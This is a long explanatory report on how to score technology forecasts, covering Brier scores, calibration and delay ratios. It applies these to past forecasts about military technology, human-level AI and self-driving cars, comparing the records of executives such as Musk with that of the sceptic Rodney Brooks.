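# Whose technology forecasts have held up: executives, academics or forecasters

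## How can a technology forecast be scored?

A technology forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do, or how widely people will use it, by some later date. Investors, governments and people choosing careers act on such forecasts. Over roughly the past decade, people have made many forecasts about self-driving cars, the automation of jobs and milestones in artificial intelligence (AI). Enough of the dates have passed to check who was right, and how far and in which direction the others were wrong.

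The forecasters fall into five loose groups. Company leaders, such as Elon Musk of Tesla, announce dates for their own products and rarely give a probability. Academic researchers publish studies that estimate, for example, what share of jobs machines could do. Surveys collect the opinions of domain experts, who are chosen for their professional knowledge regardless of their forecasting record. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), begun in 2016, which polls published AI researchers. Superforecasters are people whom organisers chose for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Forecasting platforms, such as the websites Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, collect many people's probabilities on questions with set rules and combine them into a crowd forecast. The groups overlap, since an AI researcher can also post forecasts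 on Metaculus.

### What a forecast has to state

A statement can be scored only if it specifies an event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Brooks (2026) predicts that two companies, Google's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and adds, "No one else matters." The prediction runs to the end of 2035, but Brooks gives no probability and no test for whether self-driving cars have succeeded or whether a company matters. If a third company were running taxis in twenty cities by then but losing money on every ride, Brooks and a critic could both claim to be right.

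A resolved question is one whose answer is known under criteria that the organisers fixed in advance. One example is Good Judgment Open's *Before 2017, will Google announce that it will conduct public testing* (2016), which concerned fully autonomous vehicles in a US city. The site defined public testing as letting members of the general public use the cars, as in Uber's Pittsburgh trial. It also listed the four cities where Google was already testing without the public, which did not count. Some 229 people gave probabilities. Google made no such announcement by 31 December 2016, so the question closed as "no".

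Many public forecasts have only some of these parts. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood, writing as codinghorror, announced a $10,000 charity bet with a fellow programmer, John Carmack, who says that "level 5" cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Level 5 is the top of an industry scale, where the car does all the driving in all conditions. The even stakes suggest that Carmack thinks the chance is better than 50%, but not whether he would say 55% or 95%. The difference matters because, as Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a forecaster who gets half of her predictions right looks very different if she held them with 50% confidence than if she held them with 90%.

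### Two scores for probabilities

Meteorologists had argued about how to grade forecasts for half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now carries his name. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and his complaint was that existing systems tempted forecasters to play the score instead of saying what they expected. For yes-or-no questions, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let oᵢ be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions,

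Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Picking probabilities at random gives about 0.33, which Levermore (2023) uses as a reference value in grading the 2016 ESPAI. Brier summed over both answers, rain and no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and this report halves the figures it takes from his article below.

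Because the error is squared, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her choice of p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q.

The log score has the same property. If qᵢ is now the probability the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened,

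Log score = (1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ

A perfect log score is 0, and more negative scores are worse; always forecasting 50% gives −0.69. The Brier and log scores treat confident misses differently. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that then happens adds 0.98 to her Brier total, and if she had said 0.1%, she would have added only slightly more, 1.00. The log scores for those two forecasts are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity.

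Three questions about self-driving cars illustrate the arithmetic. The Metaculus crowd gave a 35% chance to *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015) and 66% to *Will a Self-Driving Car be available for ride service* (Metaculus, 2016), which had a deadline at the end of 2018. In the tournament described in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge* (Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, 2018), the crowd gave a 15% chance that Waymo would launch a public driverless service before 1 July 2018.

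| Question | Probability of yes | Outcome | Squared gap | Log of probability given to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous cars by 2018 | 35% | No | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Self-driving ride service by end of 2018 | 66% | No | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Public Waymo service before July 2018 | 15% | Yes | 0.72 | −1.90 |
| Average | | | 0.43 | −1.14 |

On these three questions a person who had shrugged and said 50% each time would have done better on both scores.

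### Calibration, and telling likely from unlikely

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be unhelpful. Brier worked through ten forecasts for ten occasions, three of which had rain. Someone who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21, but would not have shown when rain was more likely. The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.10, because they gave high probabilities to the wet occasions and low ones to the dry.

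Discrimination is the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster can have it without being calibrated. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained 7% of the time when the stated probability was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts ranked the occasions sensibly but overstated the chance of rain at the high end.

The Brier score mixes both abilities, and simple algebra separates them. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability pₖ. Let nₖ be the number of forecasts in a group, fₖ the share of its events that happened, and b the base rate, the share of all events that happened. Then

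Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The term with pₖ − fₖ is calibration error. The term with fₖ − b is discrimination, which lowers the score. The remaining term, b(1 − b), depends only on the events. For the forecaster who always says 30%, calibration error and discrimination are both zero, so the score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Checking calibration requires many forecasts, and technology forecasters rarely make enough. Of the 32 AI tasks in Levermore's analysis, the surveyed experts had given only one more than a 90% chance of being feasible by the time he checked. One task is too small a sample to show whether the experts were well calibrated at that level of confidence.

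### Promises with a date and no probability

Most announcements by executives contain only a date. The natural measure for these is the delay ratio, which is the time a development took divided by the time the forecaster said it would take. A ratio of 1 means the development arrived on time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long as forecast.

A forecast of when something will happen can be scored by its delay ratio, which is the time the event took divided by the time the forecast allowed. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, report that Google announced its first public testing programme, in Phoenix, on 25 April 2017. Someone who had promised this by the end of 2016 when the forecasting question opened, on 16 September 2016, would have allowed 106 days. It took 221, for a delay ratio of 2.1.

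When a promised technology has not yet arrived, the ratio is only a minimum. According to Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Musk said on 23 April 2019 that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020. That gave Tesla 618 days, counting to the end of 2020. By 1 January 2026, after 2,445 days, Tesla's paid service in Austin still had only dozens of cars, by Brooks's account. The ratio was already about 4.0, and it rises by about 0.6 with each further year. An average that leaves out undelivered technologies because their final delay is unknown will make the people who made the wildest promises look more accurate than they were.

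The same delay also gives a higher ratio when the promise was for a shorter period. In July 2020 Musk predicted level 5 autonomy by the end of that year. No company claimed to have it by the start of 2026, so that promise had a ratio of at least 11, even though it had the same deadline as the promise of a million robotaxis. It makes sense to give the delay in years alongside the ratio.

### Baselines

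A forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with the score from the simplest method, which is to assume no change. Kapoor and colleagues describe a 2017–18 tournament in which nine questions concerned electric vehicles, including sales, charging stations and a possible Tesla factory in China. The correct answer to eight of the nine was "no" or the lowest option offered, so someone who always chose that answer would have got those eight right without knowing anything about electric vehicles.

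Brooks's long list of dated predictions from 2018 consists mostly of claims that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Whenever such a claim proves correct, someone who expected no change was right too. The claims were still a useful rebuke to executives who were promising earlier dates, but they are weak evidence that Brooks can predict when a technology will arrive.

Trend extrapolation, the other simple baseline, continues the past rate of change. Battery packs for electric cars had fallen in cost by about 14% a year, to around $410 per kilowatt-hour in 2014. Two more years at that rate gives roughly $303. Kapoor and MacDuffie asked forecasters in their tournament whether the 2016 average would be below $300. The trend implied a probability close to 50%, while a no-change forecast of $410 implied "no". The crowd's probability of "yes" started in the mid-50s and rose to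 87%, largely because Tesla and General Motors had reported costs well under the threshold. The answer was yes. Moving from about 55% to 87% cut the squared gap between forecast and outcome from 0.20 to 0.02, which is how much the forecasters improved on the trend.

A forecast should be compared with a baseline as well as with other people's forecasts. On the ride-service question that the Metaculus crowd put at 66%, the crowd forecast earned +21.1 on the site's peer score, which compares it with individual participants, and −14.8 on the baseline score, where a constant 50% earns zero. Pooling had produced a better forecast than the typical participant's, but a worse one than a constant 50%. Muehlhauser found that most past long-range forecasts had no recorded baseline.

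### Why comparisons between groups are often unfair

A forecaster's average score depends partly on how hard the questions are. In December 2022 Metaculus users began forecasting whether an ordinary person could take a driverless taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour a year later (*On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take*, 2022). The crowd gave it a 1% chance and the question resolved "no", so the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.0001. Adding nine questions that easy to the three in the table would lower the average Brier score from 0.43 to 0.11 without any improvement in foresight. The mix of subjects also matters. When Open Philanthropy (2023) scored a set of Metaculus questions on AI, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low overall, but they had been too low on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which AI systems are scored) and too high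 on computing power and the number of research papers.

Forecasts also differ in how far ahead they look and in which date's estimate is scored. Through the summer of 2016, the Good Judgment crowd gave about an 80% chance that Chinese electric-car sales would reach 500,000 that year, but its final estimate was 7%. Sales came to 507,000. The squared gap is 0.04 for the summer estimate and 0.86 for the final one. The cleanest remedy is to ask everyone the same questions at the same time, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did in 2022 with superforecasters and domain experts.

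Selective memory can also distort the record. Muehlhauser observes that writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, while writers who think it hopeless list a few disasters. The second group could cite the Waymo question in the table, one of only two among the 17 in its tournament on which the crowd was still wrong when the answer came in. Nobody cites the question about the number of public hydrogen stations. A list drawn up beforehand is much better evidence. Brooks has a slide of forecasts about driverless cars taken from a web page as it stood on 27 March 2017. Hindsight did not influence which forecasts were included, though newsworthiness probably did.

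Even with a fixed list of predictions, people can disagree about what happened. Good Judgment ruled in March 2018 that Waymo had launched a public driverless service. Metaculus, under its own criteria, ruled that no self-driving ride service was available by the end of that year. Brooks refused to count even the Phoenix-area service that Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, because remote staff still oversaw the cars. He has since conceded that Waymo's San Francisco taxis look and feel like something he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, but he does not accept them as driverless because they still rely on human help. Brooks also predicted that such services would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* relaxes the definition for that prediction to include remotely assisted cars, which makes his claim harder to satisfy. He also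 marked the prediction correct about eighteen months early.

A forecast can become impossible to score if the measure it relies on changes. Kapoor and MacDuffie had to void a question that had already drawn 662 forecasts after the US Department of Energy changed how it counted employers in a car-charging scheme. Even an explicit rule can require guesswork. The 2016 ESPAI defined a task as feasible when a well-resourced laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had met this definition by February 2023, but gave a 90% range of 7 to 15.

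## How accurate were older technology forecasts?

Researchers have checked several large collections of old technology forecasts, some dating from the 1960s, against what happened. For forecasts that looked more than ten years ahead, hit rates range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted as a hit.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 4 or 5 meant the prediction was wrong or absurd. About 45%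 of the innovations passed, with an average rating of 2 or lower. The best-rated forecasts included business computers everywhere and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were rated near the bottom.

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. His main evidence is the book's second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows chances of up to 83%, so the main hundred should all have been above 83%. A forecaster who gave each of the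 hundred a 92.5% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and on a looser reading of "great likelihood" they were still overconfident, but less so.

Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while none of the eight other fields, which included defence, aerospace and health, did better than 50%. He attributes the difference to computing's steady trends of rising capability and falling costs, which were already under way in 1967 and continued.

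### Which methods and horizons did better

The Tauri Group, a consultancy, scored a wider set of technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, which wanted to know which kinds to trust. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported results from the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a 1990 forecast for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

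*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by that rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead. Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate on timing, while expert panels more often predicted events that eventually happened.

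Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

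Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, then commissioned a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead about technology and other subjects, such as population and the economy. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. The success rates below use the same 30% rule and leave out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

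| Method | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trend analysis | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The result for experts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of those 61 forecasts came from a 1964 study by Gordon and Helmer of the RAND Corporation. One of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Similarly, half of the 38 successes for numerical trends came from a single NASA report. Without that report, the success rate for trends drops to about 37%, about the same as for models.

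Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat guessing. But expert opinion scored only 17% after Mullins removed outliers. Mullins had tested whether any method was clearly worse than guessing, found none, and took this as evidence that all were better. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find its model of random guessing convincing.

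Two of the earlier findings look less secure after the 2018 study. Only 19 of 58 expert forecasts came true at all, on time or not, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from numerical trends. This is the reverse of what Fye and colleagues had found, though again it mostly reflects one panel from 1964. Long-range forecasts also succeeded much more often than the 14% found earlier. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour, which may explain some of the improvement. The 30% rule also lets a thirty-year forecast miss by up to nine years either way, so similar success rates do not mean similar precision. The sample contained no forecasts shorter than ten years, so it can't overturn the finding that short forecasts do better.

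Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In the 2018 study, however, Mullins could calculate an error in years only when the predicted event had happened, which was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. Like delay ratios, this measure leaves out the most overoptimistic forecasts.

### Why the hit rates differ so much

Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the highest figure. They collected 81 statements about the ground-warfare technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements from 0 (untrue) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

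| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 33 years ahead | Average panel rating of 2 or lower | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Those for 11 or more years ahead | Event within the 30% margin | 14% |
| Mullins | 435, for 10 or more years ahead | Event within the 30% margin or the forecaster's own range | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 20 to 30 years ahead | Technology available somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

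Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use. A forecast got full marks if the weapon arrived fifteen years early, whereas Fye and colleagues would have marked a twenty-year forecast with the same error as wrong. A forecast could also get full marks if no army had bought the weapon in quantity. This is a reasonable way to grade forecasts of what engineers will be able to build, but it is little help in judging forecasts of when people will use the technology.

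Other choices also affected the score. Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements and rewrote conditional ones as plain predictions. Their list includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms and another that one would operate on an aerial gunship, so at least one of the two had to be wrong. They finished grading by 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due. Their main reservation is that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone in their sample predicting them. They give the figure as "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025).

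The difference between fields is harder to attribute to the scoring rule. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's panel had found the same advantage for computing, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots, using different forecasts and scoring rules. Albright's explanation, that computing had steady trends to extend, is also consistent with the success of numerical methods, but none of the three studies tested it directly.

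### Early predictions of human-level AI

Some of the most confident errors came from academics who helped found AI. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. No machine fitted either description by 2020, so the delay ratios were at least 2.8 for Simon's forecast and 6.3 for the eight-year limit attributed to Minsky.

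Sceptics made confident errors too. Armstrong, a researcher who has studied AI predictions, pointed out in a talk that participants in the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped to get close to human-level AI in a few months. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had almost reached its limit.

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what most researchers thought. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London, and most of them put human-level machine intelligence at least 50 years away (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky, and nothing before 2022 proved them wrong. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published predictions lean towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more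 likely to get published.

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the main attempt to study predictions of human-level AI systematically. It used a database of 95 predictions that gave a date for its arrival, most commonly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In a summary of the same research, *AI timeline predictions* reports that predictions whose dates had not yet passed in 2012 looked much like those that had already failed. It found no evidence for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive towards the end of their own lives.

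The clustering suggests that many predictors chose a date that was comfortably far off instead of working from evidence of progress. The latest predictions could still be right, since someone who says "twenty years" every year will be right once if the technology ever arrives. A list of public statements also gives little weight to polls. Armstrong and Sotala appear to have counted Michie's whole survey as one prediction.

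Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to an error in building and interpreting a spreadsheet. The main clue was that the public dataset did not sort people into experts and non-experts (AI Impacts, *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*). Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error. Their data therefore cannot show whether AI researchers predict better than other people.

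Most of the more recent predictions of human-level AI can't yet be judged right or wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### How much depends on the grader

The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were exactly right and just 3% wrong, according to Andy Hinesight, a professional futurist's blog. The programmer Dan Luu, in a review of several futurists' records, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Some of the gap could come from counting different predictions. But graders also have to decide whether a prediction about daily life has come true if the device exists only in a laboratory, and forecasters grading themselves have a reason to say yes. Luu describes Kurzweil as prone to "rounding up" facts in his own favour.

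Independent graders need judgement too. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made this true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Albright's panel agreed readily about satellite broadcasts to homes but split over items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". In Mullins's study, 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation, and the people interpreting them already knew how things had turned out.

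Few of the old forecasts came with probabilities, so these studies could count hits but could not properly test calibration. Removing the hedges made the forecasts easier to grade but discarded what the forecasters had said about their own doubts. Kott and Perconti's scoring penalized a miss equally whether the writer had promised a weapon or only thought it possible.

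## Who was right about when self-driving cars would arrive?

Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in 15 American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, but no major carmaker sells a car that can drive from door to door without its owner's supervision. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" could have referred to either kind of car. Company leaders' forecasts were too early under most interpretations, though several of their dates were right under a generous one. Brooks, the best-known sceptic, was right about how slowly driverless taxis would spread, but he expected the first convenient service more than seven years later than it arrived.

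### What has arrived, and when

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver can look away until an alert sounds. Level 4 cars need no driver within a set area or under set conditions, and Level 5 cars would need none anywhere. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and no company offers Level 5. Executives rarely named a level and instead spoke of "full autonomy" or "driverless cars", so anyone scoring their forecasts has to decide which outcome fits each claim.

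| Outcome | When it happened | Forecasts to judge by it |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public can pay for a ride with nobody in the driver's seat | October 2020 near Phoenix, August 2022 in Wuhan | The first driverless taxis |
| One company runs such taxis in ten US cities | 2026 | Fleets in many cities |
| A private buyer can own a car that needs no supervision | Not yet | Cars "on the market" or "available to the consumer" |
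| Driverless cars make up a large share of sales or travel | Not yet | Adoption studies, the end of car ownership |

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted Waymo in 15 cities at the end of October, up from six metropolitan areas in February, when the company was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for the ten largest local fleets, which add up to about 3,600 cars, a third of them in San Francisco. Waymo still loses money, and the Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter.

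The best data come from California, where operators must report to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from these reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles there that quarter, nearly half of them without a rider. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, so at that rate Waymo accounts for about 0.04% of the state's traffic.

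The same reports show that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per hundred rides. Some rides may have needed help more than once, so at least about 96% of rides needed no such help.

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a safety monitor in each. By July 2026 customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, only 380,000 of them without a monitor, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). The total without a monitor had passed one million miles by 3 September, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). In early November, IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) listed seven cities in Texas and Florida where the cars carry no monitor.

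Tesla announced on 2 December that its taxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that this may include supervised driving and uses a crowd-sourced tracker to put the fleet at more than 1,300 cars. Waymo had passed 300 million miles by late October (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026). Owners of ordinary Teslas still have to supervise them, but Tesla's head of AI now expects that to change around the second quarter of 2027 (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026).

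The Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and driven more than 390 million kilometres, 34 million of them in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. The city count is less impressive than it looks because, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), the cities range from places where Baidu is only testing to places where it runs taxis with no staff on board. Wuhan, where Baidu began its fully driverless commercial service in August 2022, was the most advanced. Baidu stopped taking paid orders there after many of its cars stalled in late March 2026, and it has been bringing the service back in stages.

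Waymo also had to keep its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026. The table uses the date a service first existed, so a forecaster gets full credit even if the service later shrank or closed.

### How the executives did

Brooks's slide of forecasts from March 2017 is the fairest sample of what executives were promising. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) reported that none had come true and that several companies had pushed back their dates. In *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023), he wrote that the forecasts "were all wrong, at least so far". Brooks had a stake in that verdict because he had publicly bet his reputation on slower progress. A few of the forecast dates had also not yet passed.

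The table below lists a dozen statements, most from the same period. Each ratio compares the actual wait with the promised one, which is counted from the middle of the month in which the company or person spoke to the end of the promised year. For anything that has not arrived, the actual wait is counted to 5 December 2026, so the ratio is a minimum.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Outcome | Delay ratio |
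|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Oct 2012 | Driverless cars on the market no later than 2018 | Public taxi rides in 2020, no cars on sale | At least 2.3 (1.3 if rides count) |
| Nissan | Aug 2013 | Fully autonomous cars available to consumers by 2020, including in city traffic | None on sale | At least 1.8 |
| Daimler's chairman | Jan 2014 | Fully autonomous vehicles could be on the market by 2025 | None on sale | At least 1.1 |
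| Elon Musk | Oct 2014 | In five or six years, sleep in the car and wake at the destination | Owners still have to supervise | At least 2.0 |
| Elon Musk | Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Owners still have to supervise | At least 5.5 |
| Baidu | Jan 2016 | Large numbers of self-driving cars on the road within three years | First fully driverless commercial service in Aug 2022 | At least 2.2 |
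| Ford | Aug 2016 | Fully self-driving vehicles by 2021, for ride services first | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| nuTonomy | Aug 2016 | Self-driving taxi fleets in ten cities by 2020 | Not achieved | At least 2.4 |
| Lyft | Sept 2016 | Autonomous cars give most Lyft rides by 2021 | Not achieved | At least 1.9 |
| Honda | June 2017 | Automated motorway driving in 2020 | Level 3 car in March 2021, for slow traffic only | 1.05 |
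| Elon Musk | Apr 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | About 1,300 by Dec 2026 | At least 4.5 |
| Elon Musk | Oct 2024 | Driverless Teslas giving paid rides in 2025 | Rides without a monitor began in early 2026 | About 1.1 |

The median ratio is about 2, and it will keep rising because nine of the twelve promises have still not been met as worded. The promises are well-known statements, not a random sample, so the ratio describes famous promises better than it describes the car industry as a whole.

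Honda's forecast was the most accurate of the carmakers'. The company promised a particular feature for its own cars three and a half years ahead, and it leased the first of a hundred Legend saloons with that feature about two months late. The system also fell slightly short of the promise, since it works only in motorway jams, at up to about 50 kilometres an hour. Honda was also aiming for Level 4 by about 2025, but it has no such car on sale.

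Daimler's ratio is low for a different reason, which is that the chairman allowed twelve years, so a miss of nearly one year hardly affects it. By Brooks's account, a later chairman announced a "reality check" on self-driving cars in November 2019, six years before the original date. A company that publicly gives up on a date early is more useful to a planner than one that keeps it until the last month, but the delay ratio is the same for both.

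### Musk's yearly promises

Musk has publicly commented on when self-driving cars would arrive every year since 2013. His first statement is the easiest to defend. In September 2013 he said that Tesla should be able to do 90% of miles autonomously within three years. He did not say whether a driver would have to supervise, and Tesla's later software could plausibly meet the figure with a driver watching.

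In October 2014, Elon Musk predicted that owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them in five or six years. By the end of 2015 he had cut this to two years, and every year from then to 2023 he predicted full autonomy within two years. In February 2019 he was "certain" that Tesla's software would be feature-complete that year, and he expected it to be safe to sleep during the drive by the end of 2020. In December 2020 he was "100%" confident of Level 5 in 2021. In August 2023 he called himself the boy who cried FSD (Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance package), then predicted that it would be better than a human driver by the end of that year.

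A forecaster who gave nine such yearly promises a 90% chance each, and was wrong every time, would have a Brier score of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Musk often added that approval would be up to the regulators, which partly excuses late deployment. That caveat doesn't excuse the claims about what the software could do, because Tesla itself says that the version meant to drive customers' cars unsupervised is still to come.

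One of his claims was false from the start, not just early. In January 2017 he said that every Tesla built since October 2016 had the sensors and computing power for at least Level 4. Lambert quotes an October 2026 question in which Tesla shareholders said the company had acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3, a later and more powerful computer, cannot support unsupervised driving. Tesla skipped that question and took lower-ranked ones. The 2017 claim cannot come true later, so it has no meaningful delay ratio.

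Musk's forecast of October 2024 was far better. He said that driverless Teslas would be giving paid rides in 2025, and the first rides without a monitor came within weeks of the deadline. By then Tesla was preparing a small service in a single city, and a few working cars were enough to make the forecast true. His next forecast was about scale, and it was too optimistic, like his earlier ones. In July 2025 he said that Tesla's taxis would be available to half the US population by the end of the year. The seven cities that IT之家 listed in November 2026 have about 7 million people, or about 2% of Americans, and Tesla serves only parts of some of them. Reaching half the population has already taken about three times as long as he predicted.

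### Brooks's predictions, including the bad one

Brooks published his own dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to mark them every New Year's Day for 32 years. Of his 18 entries on cars, 15 give an earliest year and three say that something won't happen before 2050. Only one entry, on a big city closing a district to human drivers, also gives a latest year. He colours an entry green once its earliest date arrives and the event hasn't happened, red if the event comes sooner, and blue if he was too optimistic.

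The entries on taxis are the ones that separate him from the executives.

| Brooks's prediction | Earliest date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on hours and weather | 2022 | Cruise began charging for night rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
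| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 | Probably right |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 | Wrong by seven and a half years |
| A major city bans human-driven cars and parking from a sizeable district | 2027, and by 2031 | No such ban yet | Open |

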